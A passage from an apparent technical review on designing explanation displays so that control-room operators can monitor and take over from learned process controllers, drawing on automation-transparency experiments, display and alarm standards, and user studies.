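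In the earlier case, pump 2 is close to its maximum. If the operator also wants level 2 to stay where it is, the display would put level 1's target mark at +21 mm and the end of its reach at about +12 mm. Without knowing anything about the policy, the operator would see at once that the equipment can't raise level 1 that far and hold level 2 steady. If the operator allows level 2 to rise, the reach extends and the target comes within it.

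This seems the best starting point for a learned controller, because the operator reads only one diagram and can compare the target with the plant directly. But the reach shows what the pumps and pipes can do, not what the policy will do. If training rarely included pump 2 at its maximum, the policy may stop well short of +12 mm, so the mark should be labelled "equipment limit" rather than "controller can reach". The choice is also based on reasoning, not on an experiment comparing the three options.

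### Seeing into and seeing through

All three options assume that operators should see the controller. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) explains that designers who ask for "transparent" automation may want opposite things. In human-factors research, the word usually means that operators can observe the automation's goals, activity, inner workings and effects. In fields such as remote operation, it means that people can see through the technology, which works so well that they seem to be dealing directly with the task.

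EID partly uses "transparent" in the second sense. Vicente and Rasmussen begin with a 1974 passage in which Rasmussen asks for a "transparent" display through which operators could control the process directly. Operators would look through such a display without noticing it, and if it also left out the controller, they would not see the automation either.

Skraaning and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to show the danger of hidden automation. Its larger engines sat further forward on the wing and made the nose more likely to rise too steeply. Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was rising too steeply, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier models. The designers assumed that pilots would never need to intervene, and Boeing left the software out of the flight manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. In two fatal accidents,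 faulty sensor readings triggered the software, and the pilots fought a system they couldn't see or understand.

They don't conclude that designers should always expose automation. Electronic stability control in cars brakes individual wheels without involving the driver, and it saves many lives. A screen full of details about every automatic function would also overload operators. They know of no guidance on when to expose automation and when to hide it.

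An operator may have to take over from the automation and run the pumps, whereas a driver never has to brake the wheels separately by hand. Hiding a learned controller would therefore be easier to justify if it only adjusted the setpoint of a familiar PID controller, as the Siemens formula does, since operators could fall back on the PID controller.

Skraaning and colleagues distinguish three levels of operator comprehension, which they relate to glass, translucent and black boxes.

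| Comprehension | What the operator understands | Possible form for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The inner workings of the automation | A control formula short enough to read |
| Attainable | A simplified reason for what otherwise opaque automation does | A target, an active limit or a forecast |
| Minimal | Nothing about the automation, which seems invisible | A picture of the plant without the controller |

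They suggest that attainable comprehension may be the right goal when the automation is too complex to understand fully. But by their definition, the simplified reason should help operators justify the automation's decisions and build trust in them, and a plausible but unfaithful reason could do that equally well. For a takeover, the simplified reason should be judged by whether it gives the operator correct expectations. Skraaning and colleagues also see no substitute for testing such designs in realistic conditions.

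### The case for learned controllers

The main advantage of a plant-centred display is that it doesn't depend on the policy. With the drifted valve, a rollout on the old model would still predict that the next setpoint change would succeed, while the mass balance would already show water in the wrong place. The operator could send someone to check the valve before relying on the controller for another manoeuvre. The display also remains useful after the operator takes over, when forecasts of the policy's moves no longer apply.

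The display's main weakness is that it doesn't show what the controller will do next. When the controller slows pump 1 at the start of the original manoeuvre, the display would correctly show 9.8 millilitres per second entering tank 1 and 10.0 leaving. This gives the operator a reason to speed pump 1 up again, but the mass balance doesn't show that pump 2 will soon reverse the fall in tank 1's level. An accurate picture of the plant could therefore make an unnecessary takeover more likely.

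The target mark would help a little, since it would confirm that the controller has received the new setpoint. The display also needs a rollout's prediction for pump 2. Designers could draw measured flows as solid lines and predicted ones as dashed lines, so that the operator can stop relying on the forecast and still use the rest of the picture.

For a real plant, much of the work is in the analysis. Someone has to work out the balances for each unit, check which flows can be determined from the instruments, and update the display when the equipment changes. The analysis of a column or refinery unit must also account for energy and composition. The method's name doesn't guarantee quality. *Ecological interface design two decades on*, a review of the method's applications, found that projects varied in how they used its two fundamental components. A plant manager who is offered an "ecological"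 display should therefore ask which balances it calculates and what an operator would see if one of them failed.

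## Fitting explanations into control-room display standards

Forecasts, lists of limits and mass balances take up space on screens that are already full. Control rooms also have design rules for those screens, mainly to keep operators from missing one abnormal reading among hundreds of normal ones.

### High-performance displays

The best-known sources of these rules are ISA-101, the International Society of Automation's standard for operator screens; the display guidelines of the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group; and Publication 201, a control-room guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). Designers often call the resulting style "high-performance".

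In this style, designers draw pipes, vessels and normal readings in muted greys and keep bright colours for abnormal states, so one red mark stands out. They show each value against its normal range, not just as a number. For tank 1, that could be a small bar with the normal range, 10 to 15 cm, shaded and a pointer at the current level. The operator can then spot an abnormal level without having to remember the normal range.

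The screens form a hierarchy, typically with four levels. The first is an overview of everything one operator is responsible for. The second has displays for each unit, where operators do most of their routine work. The third shows details of single pieces of equipment, and the fourth consists of diagnostic screens.

### Alarm limits

Alarm guidance limits how often a system may interrupt the operator. The long-standing benchmark is an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes during steady operation, and about two is the most an operator can manage. Ten or more alarms in ten minutes count as a flood.

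The two main documents are ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), or ISA-18.2, and the fourth edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), or EEMUA 191. An American standards store lists the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 as historical, so designers should check for a successor. The new edition of EEMUA 191 adds material on remote sites and aligns its terms with the standards, according to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).

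An allowance of one alarm every ten minutes comes to 144 a day. The detector for unfamiliar states in the earlier example would add about 14 false warnings a day, a tenth of that allowance. Three controllers with such detectors would use nearly a third of it.

According to a white paper from Digital Refining, some plants count the operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection in their safety calculations, but assume an unrealistic probability that the operator will fail to respond, especially where alarm rates have exceeded the manageable maximum. Extra warnings from a learned controller could therefore weaken protection unrelated to the controller.

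According to Siemens (2021), engineers shouldn't configure an alarm if the operator doesn't need to respond to it. "Controller can no longer hold level 1" passes this test, but "Controller near a limit" fails because an optimizing controller is often near a limit.

### Rules for learned controllers

ISA-18.2 covers all alarms that operators receive through the control system, so it applies to a learned controller's alarms. Guidance written specifically for AI applies less directly. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN (2022 to 2025), covers forecasting, anomaly detection and image inspection. In all three, a person acts on the model's output, and the guidebook doesn't cover models that move the valves themselves.

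The guidebook also cites the EU AI Act. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and Article 14 requires effective human oversight. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the new dates for the high-risk duties. Whether a particular plant controller counts as high-risk depends on what it does. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14, as quoted in the guidebook, specifies what should appear on a screen.

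### Space and attention as a budget

The four-tank plant has eight ordinary readings: four levels, two setpoints and two pump speeds. Suppose a designer adds every explanation of the plant's controller to the screen that shows these readings.

| Explanation | Items |
|---|---|
| Predicted levels and pump speeds | 4 |
| Margins for the lower tanks and pumps | 4 |
| Attribution of two pump speeds to six inputs | 12 |
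| Parts of the reward | 3 |
| Warning of an unfamiliar state | 1 |
| Total | 24 |

The display would then show three times as many items about the controller as about the plant. Half of the controller items would be attribution bars, which are among the slowest to interpret. But some items add less to the display than others. A predicted level drawn as a continuation of an existing trend adds a line to a chart the operator already reads, while a new bar chart needs its own scale and labels.

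### What process operators ask for

In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) began by interviewing and observing ten control-room operators at two Swedish pulp and paper plants, in hour-long sessions during live shifts. The operators were controlling the kappa value, which measures how much lignin remains in the pulp and typically has a target of 30.

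When kappa drifted, operators plotted related variables on one chart and looked for a deviation in the past eight hours. If that wasn't enough, they went back weeks, months or a year to find a similar situation and see what had worked. The researchers based their prototype on this practice. A neural network forecasts kappa, and the screen shows five similar past cases in which kappa stayed within a chosen range, beside bars showing how much each sensor influenced the forecast.

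Five operators tried the display in February 2024. Four said the past cases and the bars together best helped them understand the forecast. Three said the past cases alone helped them find an adjustment to make, and one said both did. The researchers saw some operators rely mainly on the historical comparison, whatever they said in the survey. Operators wanted more context about each case, such as its date and any outside influences, to judge whether it was similar. The test had a serious flaw, since some sensor names on the screen were wrong and the researchers had to ask participants to treat it as a mock-up.

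The prototype would also need different colours. It draws the current case as a red line, even when nothing is wrong, and the target range in green. On a high-performance display, an operator would take the red line for an alarm.

Other studies report mixed results for attribution. *Human-centered Explainable-AI* reports on-site tests with control-room operators in copper mining and paper manufacturing, where the importance of each input was not enough as an explanation on its own. But according to the EXPLAIN Project, power-plant operators who tried an anomaly-detection dashboard rated attribution its most helpful feature, because it could direct a field operator to the fault. The difference probably comes from the task. Knowing which sensor matters gives operators most of what they need to find a fault, but only a small part of what they need to choose a new setting.

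The power-plant operators also preferred to call up the dashboard when they wanted it than to have it always visible. But they insisted that the AI should only alert them, not act, which makes their preference for an on-demand display harder to apply to a learned controller. An operator who receives an alert can read the explanation before deciding what to do, but a controller that acts every 20 seconds doesn't wait for the operator to read it.

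The guidebook leaves open whether explanations should sit inside the process displays. Putting them there lets operators relate them to what the plant is doing. A separate screen makes operators less likely to confuse explanations with process data, but it competes for their attention. The guidebook also warns that operators often don't distinguish an AI model from the method that explains it, so a poor explanation may make them distrust a good controller, or the reverse.

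Operators can also help design the screens, not just comment on them, an approach called participatory design. Hashmati, Wärnberg and Brorsson (2025) used it in *EXplainable AI Interfaces with (and for) Expert Operators*. It suits a field where experts are scarce, but testing a screen with the few people who helped design it can't show how well other operators will use it.

### Different explanations for different roles

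Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer (2023), in *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, argue that each user role needs its own explanation. They worked with manufacturers, reviewing designs every two weeks for six months and less often after that. They identified three kinds of user. A machine operator has little time and needs to catch only obvious mistakes. A field expert checks the model against knowledge of the process. An AI expert has to find out why a prediction was wrong. This is a position paper, and the researchers had not yet tested whether tailoring explanations helps.

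One proposal is to fit decision trees of different depths to the AI model and choose the depth that suits the user. Shallow trees are quicker to read but less accurate. Operators, who have to act on the explanation at once, would get the shallowest trees and therefore the least faithful explanation. For a learned controller, it would be safer to give operators fewer facts and keep each one exact, such as "Pump 2 is at its maximum", which is as short as any simplified rule.

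### Where each explanation belongs

A reasonable placement follows from what operators do at each level.

| Level | What the operator does there | What to show about the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Notices trouble | Whether it is on, restricted or off; the smallest margin and the time left; a mark for an unfamiliar state |
| Unit | Runs the unit | Predicted levels and pump speeds; active limits; the policy's move beside the applied one; the mass balance |
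| Equipment detail | Works on one pump or tank | Which limits the policy takes as inputs; the what-if tool |
| Diagnostics | Investigates, usually later | Attributions, reward bars, surrogate rules and the detector's history |

The overview has little room, so it should show only what might make an operator look further. In normal running, everything it shows about the controller can be grey. Margins suit the overview because they use the same kind of bar as any other reading.

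Trajectories belong on the unit display because operators must compare them with measured levels. They would be too small to read on an overview of several units, and operators would seldom see them on a display lower in the hierarchy. The mass balance belongs beside them because it remains useful after the operator takes over from the controller.

The what-if tool can open only when clicked, since someone has to choose a move and a duration to use it. Attributions and reward bars can go even lower in the display hierarchy, where engineers have time to interpret them.

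### An upset with two minutes to act

Suppose the level 1 transmitter in the four-tank plant fails and reads zero while both pumps are running at 3 volts. To refill tank 1, the controller raises pump 2, the tank's main supply, to the maximum of 8 volts and leaves pump 1 at 3 volts. With the dimensions used earlier, the level in the upper tank that pump 2 fills rises from 5 cm to about 27 cm in two minutes. Suppose the upper tank overflows at that height.

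The forecast doesn't help here because the rollout starts from the false zero. It shows level 1 recovering within a minute and pump 2 then slowing down, so the upper tank never gets close to overflowing. In the plant, the reading stays at zero and pump 2 never slows down.

A margin calculated from the same rollout would be just as reassuring, so the overview also needs to show the time left if the pumps stay at their present speeds. That calculation uses the upper tank's level and pump 2's speed, which do not depend on the failed transmitter, and it gives the correct two minutes.

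The operator might take 15 seconds to notice the margin and a warning that the level 1 reading is unfamiliar, then 30 seconds to check the unit display, where the trend shows level 1 dropping instantly from 10 cm to zero. A tank that full takes almost a minute to drain even with no water coming in, so the reading must be false. If the operator switches both pumps to manual at 3 volts after 45 seconds, the level in the upper tank starts to fall. The level in lower tank 1 keeps rising for a while, but neither level gets above about 18 cm.

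An attribution would also have identified the level 1 reading, but the operator would have had to leave the unit display to find it. Naming the reading in the warning gives most of the benefit in a few words. A what-if query or a typed question could easily have used up the remaining time.

This exercise supports most of the placement but changes one part. Without the second time calculation, both levels the operator has time to read would have shown a future in which the controller fixes the problem.

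### Showing more and showing less

Research on automation transparency mostly supports showing more information. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) found that people used automated advice more accurately, and made correct decisions faster, when they could see more of the reasoning behind it. Display designers, however, try to show less, because every added item makes the important ones harder to find.

One possible solution is to let operators choose how much they see. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 undergraduates. Participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how the program weighted speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the program rated better on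 each factor and how it had calculated the scores. In some blocks the display was fixed, and in others participants could choose.

Letting people choose their display made them no more accurate than giving them a fixed one. In the first experiment, people accepted correct advice 92% of the time with the fuller display, 91% with a choice and 88% with the basic one. However, the fuller display made them more likely to agree with the program in general, and no better at telling good advice from bad. They reported a higher workload when they had to choose.

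Letting people choose the fuller display was therefore unlikely to help. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that a pooled analysis of their wider work shows better accuracy with more transparency. They also kept the fuller display free of clutter and delay so that people wouldn't be discouraged from choosing it. A plant can't avoid these problems, which display standards exist to control.

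The participants' choices are more informative for a control room. They asked for the fuller display on only about four missions in ten, and 33 of the 161 never asked for it. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they had rated as difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money. An operator may likewise leave a panel closed when an upset, such as a level reading of zero, seems simple but has serious consequences. Anything needed in the first two minutes should therefore appear on the overview or unit display without a click.

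## Whether displays improve operators' performance at takeover

The undergraduates who chose their own level of transparency only had to accept or reject a program's advice, whereas an operator who takes over a plant has to notice the problem, act on it and keep working until the plant is steady. A display that helps with one of these steps may not help with the others. Ecological displays, for example, helped nuclear crews before the first alarm but not after it.

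### What to measure

Four outcomes describe how well a takeover went. The last column applies them to the earlier upset, in which the level 1 transmitter failed and the controller ran pump 2 at full speed.

| Outcome | How to measure it | In the four-tank upset |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the start of the fault to the first sign that the operator has noticed | 15 seconds |
| First action | Compare it with solutions that experts prepared beforehand | Correct: both pumps in manual at 3 volts |
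| Time to recover | Until the plant is back in its normal range and stays there | Until the real level 1 settles near 10 cm |
| Limit violations | How far and for how long a variable was beyond its limit | None, since the upper tank doesn't overflow |

Researchers can summarize a violation of an upper limit $y^{\max}$ by adding up the excess over the length $T$ of the trial:

$$V=\int_0^T \max\big(0,\;y(t)-y^{\max}\big)\,dt$$

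A level 2 cm above its limit for 30 seconds and a level 0.5 cm above it for two minutes both give 60 cm·s. If the tank overflows at 1 cm above the limit, it spills only in the first case, so researchers should record the highest level too.

Experiments should also count needless takeovers. When level 1 dips at the start of the four-tank manoeuvre, for example, the operator should leave the controller alone. If every scenario in an experiment is a real failure, operators can do well by always taking control at once, and the experiment can't show whether a display helps them tell a failure from a correct move that looks wrong.

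Workload, situation awareness and trust may help to explain why a takeover went well or badly, but they do not measure performance, since an operator can feel relaxed and well informed while a tank overflows. Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six ratings. They can measure situation awareness by pausing the simulation to ask about the plant's state (SAGAT), asking questions while the simulation runs (SPAM), or asking people to rate their own awareness afterwards (SART).

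SAGAT and SART, two measures of situation awareness, can give different results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, describes one in which a more transparent display improved SAGAT scores but not SART scores. The review suggests that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

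### An experiment with a learned controller

To test an explanation display properly, researchers would have trained operators use a realistic simulator of a plant run by a learned controller. They would compare at least three screens: the plant's ordinary displays, the same displays with the explanation added, and the same displays with extra information about the plant instead, such as a mass balance. Without the third screen, researchers couldn't tell whether operators did better because they understood the controller or because they knew more about the plant. A fourth screen could show a plausible but false explanation, to check whether the explanation's content matters.

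The scenarios would need to pull in different directions:

- The controller is right but looks wrong, as in the dip in level 1.
- A transmitter fails and the controller acts on the false reading.
- A valve has drifted, so the controller and the forecast are both wrong.
- A pump breaks down, which forces a takeover whatever the controller intended.

A forecast curve should reduce needless takeovers in the first scenario, but it could delay a necessary one in the third. If it made operators 40 seconds faster in one scenario and 40 seconds slower in another, the average would show no effect, so the researchers should report each scenario separately. They should also keep recording after the controller is off.

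Few plants can spare 48 operators for an experiment on takeover performance. Even with that many, two groups of 24 give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. A smaller benefit could easily go undetected.

The experiments that come closest each have some of these features. None of them had a learned controller running the plant.

### Three experiments in a nuclear simulator

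*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. In the first two, operators ran the plant and handled upsets while ordinary automatic devices worked in the background. These included controllers, interlocks that block an action when it would be dangerous, protections that keep critical values within bounds, and programs that switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. In the third, automation carried out the operating procedures itself.

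The summary by van de Merwe and colleagues gives the measures and the direction of each effect.

| | Experiments 1 and 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' role | Run the plant, with automatic devices helping | Watch the automation start up the plant and step in at failures |
| What the transparent version added | Automatic activity shown beside each component, detailed displays for controllers and programs, verbal messages | Two separate displays with the current step, planned actions, alerts and history |
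| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of process deviations | Better | Worse |
| Completion of the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | No difference in the first, better in the second | No difference |

Operators in the third experiment also checked system information less often when they had the extra displays, which is the opposite of what designers want from transparency. Skraaning and colleagues cite this experiment as demonstrating that information about automation can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

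The messages in the first experiment told operators which equipment had failed. In the second, some messages also gave the reason, and operators who received these reported better situation awareness than those who received messages without reasons or no messages at all. This is some evidence that adding reasons to a report of activity improves situation awareness. However, the measure was SART, a self-rating, so it may partly reflect how well informed the operators felt.

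Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency helps with automation of single components, and they advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent. They may well be right, but the experiments differed in more than the type of automation. The component displays put much of the information where operators were already looking, while the agent displays were separate screens that operators had to look away from the process to read. This could account for the missed deviations. If the separate screens were the problem, a predicted curve on the unit display might still work, but a better position for the display won't help much if the problem was agent-like automation itself.

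*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a conference presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), gives more detail about a 2009 study that appears to be the third experiment. The automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power and did basic monitoring while everything was normal. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant. The experiment also varied the staffing, the overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios.

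The researchers searched this study's performance data, video, simulator logs and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of the plant, and had process experts examine 17 probable cases. They concluded that performance had not dropped under high automation as expected. If so, the transparent displays had little lost performance to restore, which would be a third explanation for the missing benefit. The result would also be weak evidence about operators who have lost track, for instance after months of watching a controller that never failed.

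### Which experiment a learned controller resembles

Whether displays improve operators' performance at takeover depends on how much of the plant the controller runs. The Yokkaichi controller moves only two valves, and operators remain responsible for everything else, so its scope is close to that of the controllers in the first two experiments. The Kawasaki system runs much more of its unit while operators mostly watch, so the third experiment is a better comparison for that system.

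Learned controllers differ from the automation in both comparisons. A display for procedure automation can mark the current step, which operators know from their own procedures, but a learned policy has no steps to mark. Unlike a PID controller, even a small learned controller may use many measurements to move a single valve, so showing its activity beside the valve conveys less than it did in the nuclear displays.

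Which results are more relevant to a plant depends on what the operator would have to do if the controller stopped. If the operator would have to set two valves, the encouraging results are more relevant. If the operator would have to run a whole unit by hand, the third experiment is a reason to test any new display before relying on it.

### Advice during upsets in a formaldehyde plant

The first formaldehyde study used equipment much closer to that of a process plant. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), 48 volunteers, most of them students, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The simulator had 80 alarms, plus irrelevant nuisance alarms. Of the volunteers, 23 worked without the decision aid and 25 with it.

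The aid combined a dynamic influence diagram with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The diagram, a map of causes, decisions and costs with probabilities attached, covered the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and recommended a range for each action. An agent then chose a specific value, which the aid discarded if it fell outside the range. In the first scenario, the diagram recommended switching the nitrogen valve to manual and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres per hour, and an agent narrowed this to 5.6.

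The learned part therefore only gave advice, and the operator made every move. But the faults did involve taking over from automatic control:

1. The automatic pressure control on a tank fails, and the operator has to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power to slow the fall in pressure.
3. A temperature control in the heat-recovery section fails. The operator has to call for help and keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague repairs the fault on site.

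The researchers timed how long participants took to make the first switch and to reach the correct setting. The averages below appear to be in seconds and cover 21 people in each group.

| Scenario | First switch, no aid | First switch, with aid | Correct setting, no aid | Correct setting, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| 2. Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
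| 3. Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

People with the aid first switched to manual significantly sooner in scenarios 1 and 2. The time to the correct setting differed significantly only in scenario 2 (p = 0.07 in scenario 1 and 0.08 in scenario 3). In scenario 1, people with the aid switched almost three minutes earlier but reached the correct setting only 80 seconds earlier, so measuring only the time to switch would have overstated the benefit. If both times were measured from the start of the fault, people with the aid took about two and a half minutes to get from the switch to the correct setting, compared with about one minute for the others. Those with the aid may have felt less urgency because they had taken over earlier, or they may have needed time to work out the setting despite the advice.

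In scenario 3, people with the aid made the first switch 73 seconds sooner on average, but none of the differences was significant. With 21 people in each group and such varied times, even a benefit of that size can fail to reach significance, so the result isn't good evidence that the aid made no difference.

Situation awareness, however, was worse with the aid when measured by SPAM questions asked during the scenarios. People with the aid scored significantly lower on monitoring the plant and on intervention, and no better on planning. Their ratings on SART, a questionnaire given at the end, did not differ from the other group's, so SART alone would not have shown this decline. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who worked through the ordinary procedures took longer but came to understand the situation better.

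The researchers also report a lower workload with the aid, but their figures only partly support this. Frustration was lower, but mental demand, time pressure, effort and the total NASA-TLX score did not differ significantly. The difference in heart rate was borderline, with p = 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the aid's instructions were shorter than the ordinary procedures because they left out the troubleshooting steps. Some of the time saved may have come from having less to read. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier nuclear study also found a benefit. Hsieh and colleagues gave 32 graduate students a program that helped them find the right procedure for an abnormal event, and it cut both errors and decision time by 25%.

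Abbas and colleagues used the same formaldehyde simulator and 47 participants, and the two research teams overlap, so this is probably not an independent replication. They report in the abstract that situation awareness increased with the aid, but warn in the introduction of a possible decrease and of over-reliance. The fall in SPAM scores in the first study therefore needs replication before anyone treats it as settled.

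The main difficulty in applying these results to a learned controller that runs the plant is that the aids gave students the correct action. An explanation display describes the controller and leaves the operator to decide what to do. The results support the claim that students respond faster when a screen recognizes a fault and tells them what to do about it, but they don't show that knowing what a controller intended leads to the same actions.

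Advice can also leave people unprepared to work without it. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), an automated aid improved people's performance on a changing decision task. When the researchers abruptly withdrew the aid, participants showed little sign of having learned to do the task themselves. The aid's transparency had no significant effect on any measure of performance. A plant operator is in a similar position to these participants when a controller and its explanation panel fail together.

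### Handing tasks over in a cockpit simulation

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested transparency and handoffs together. Twenty-four US Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once in a simple computer simulation. They responded to warning lights, changed radio settings, kept a moving circle on a target, and held the fuel in two tanks near a set level with pumps that sometimes failed.

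An automatic system could take over a task when a model of the task demands predicted too much workload, and give it back when the workload was too low. The transparent display showed the system's state and the rationale for its actions, and the opaque one showed less. The researchers also varied how the system took over a task. In the voluntary version, it suggested automation and waited for the aviator to activate it, while in the forced version it took over without requesting approval. Each aviator worked under all four combinations of display and takeover version.

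Aviators had a higher workload with the transparent display than with the opaque one (p = 0.002), and they handled the combined tasks and the monitoring less efficiently. They understood the situation and anticipated what came next better with the opaque display (p = 0.005). Vogl and colleagues had expected transparency to reduce workload and improve situation awareness. Voluntary handoffs helped the aviators keep their understanding of the situation through a change of control (p < 0.001) and improved trust, which transparency did not significantly affect. The researchers recommend opaque displays by default, with transparency on demand or in selected phases of a flight.

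These results are a reason for caution about adding a panel when someone is already busy. The rationale concerned the system's estimate of workload, which was of little use for holding the fuel level or following the circle. A forecast of the fuel level might have helped more because it relates directly to the task, but the experiment didn't test one.

The study also varied how a person's task passed to the machine, whereas the difficult handoff in a plant is from the machine to the person. The benefit of choosing when the handoff happens may carry over to a planned takeover, such as one before maintenance, but the operator often cannot choose the moment during an upset.

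### Why the reviews disagree

Averages over many experiments look more favourable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reports that a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency greatly improved the accuracy of people working with automation and moderately improved their speed. The analysis covered both normal operation and automation failures. Situation awareness and dependence on the automation also rose.

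Van de Merwe and colleagues find a promising effect on performance and situation awareness when people respond to proposals or supervise automation. Only two of their 17 studies found a higher workload. They also describe two earlier reviews, of five experiments each, that found inconsistent results.

Skraaning and colleagues are the most sceptical. They examined the experiments behind one influential model, Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT), whose three levels cover what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Performance only sometimes improved as the model predicts, and the effects on situation awareness were weak or absent. They also found that designers had displayed different information for the same level, so the experiments were not testing quite the same thing.

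Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. In six of the 17 studies reviewed, participants judged a program's proposals, such as which uncrewed vehicle to send. In that task, the program's reasons are direct evidence about whether to accept the proposal, and accuracy is easy to score. In another six, participants only watched. In the other five, participants supervised automation and acted when necessary, which is the closest of the three tasks to a control-room takeover. The nuclear experiments count as one of these five studies.

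Twelve of the studies used people without expertise in the field, and only four used experts. Over half of the studies came from military research. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) notes that studies with experts in more realistic tasks have generally also found better performance, and lists the nuclear experiments as an example. Those experiments count as one success if counted by publication, but two of the three succeeded and the one in the most automated plant failed.

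Whether relying more on automation helps also depends on the scenario. If the automation is usually right, people who rely on it more will score higher on average. But a takeover starts when the automation is wrong or cannot continue, and more reliance could then delay the operator's response. An average that includes many normal trials will mostly reflect the benefit of reliance. The meta-analysis did include failures, which makes its result harder to dismiss, but rejecting one bad recommendation is a smaller task than returning a plant to a steady state.

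All 17 studies compared less information with more, adding each new item to what was already on the screen. They can show whether people did better or worse with the fuller display, but they weren't designed to compare different kinds of information in equal amounts. An average effect of "transparency" therefore gives little guidance to an engineer choosing between a predicted trajectory and a set of attribution bars.

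## Whether explanations raise confidence more than understanding

An explanation display changes both what operators know and how sure they feel. An operator who has watched a forecast curve all morning may feel certain that level 1 will recover, even if the curve has often been wrong. If confidence grows faster than knowledge, the operator will probably wait too long to step in when the controller fails.

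### Trust, reliance and understanding

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often a person is right. If an operator is 80% sure of each of 50 predictions about the plant, about 40 should come true. If only 25 do, the operator is overconfident.

Trust is the belief that the controller will do its job. Reliance is what the operator does, such as leaving the controller on. Understanding is the ability to predict what the controller and the plant will do. The operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI relied on it, but they didn't trust it much or understand what it was doing with the valves.

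*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues) uses "appropriate trust" for trust that matches what a system can do. By that definition, more trust is an improvement only if the operator trusted the controller too little before. If a display makes operators leave the controller alone in 90% of the cases where they have doubts, up from 80%, but doesn't help them tell good moves from bad ones, it is an improvement only if they were intervening too often before.

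| Condition of the plant | Doubtful moves that are correct | Right decisions before | Right decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| Drifted valve | 40% | 44% | 42% |

The display helps operators in the healthy plant and slightly harms them in the drifted one, but doesn't improve their understanding in either. The harm could be more serious than it looks from the percentages, because leaving a failing controller on may be far worse than taking over unnecessarily.

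A trust questionnaire would give the same result in both plants. Researchers still use such ratings as evidence that explanations work. *ReShap* (2026) includes a "trust calibration task" in which people rate their trust in a game-playing agent from 1 to 5. *CausalXRL* (2026) reports an average rating of 4.00 for the statement that people feel they can anticipate the agents' next moves. This rating is useful, but it doesn't measure how many moves people anticipated correctly.

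### Identifying an agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) measured confidence and accuracy on the same questions. They trained four neural networks to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for every moment it survived. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so it learned to die.

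One hundred people, recruited online in North America and the UK, saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision. They picked the agent's goal from the four and rated their confidence in the answer. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did from a similar position during its training
- a chart and text giving the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps
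- a sentence describing its next action
- a saliency map highlighting the parts of the screen that most influenced its next action

Guessing would give 25% correct answers. The confidence columns below combine the answers marked "confident" and "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar position | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
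| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The two displays of future outcomes did best and the saliency map did worst. But the expected rewards helped with only one goal. The agent whose goal was to die was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign, and did so about half the time. For the other three goals, they did little better than chance. With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal, which suggests that people misread the highlighting in a consistent way.

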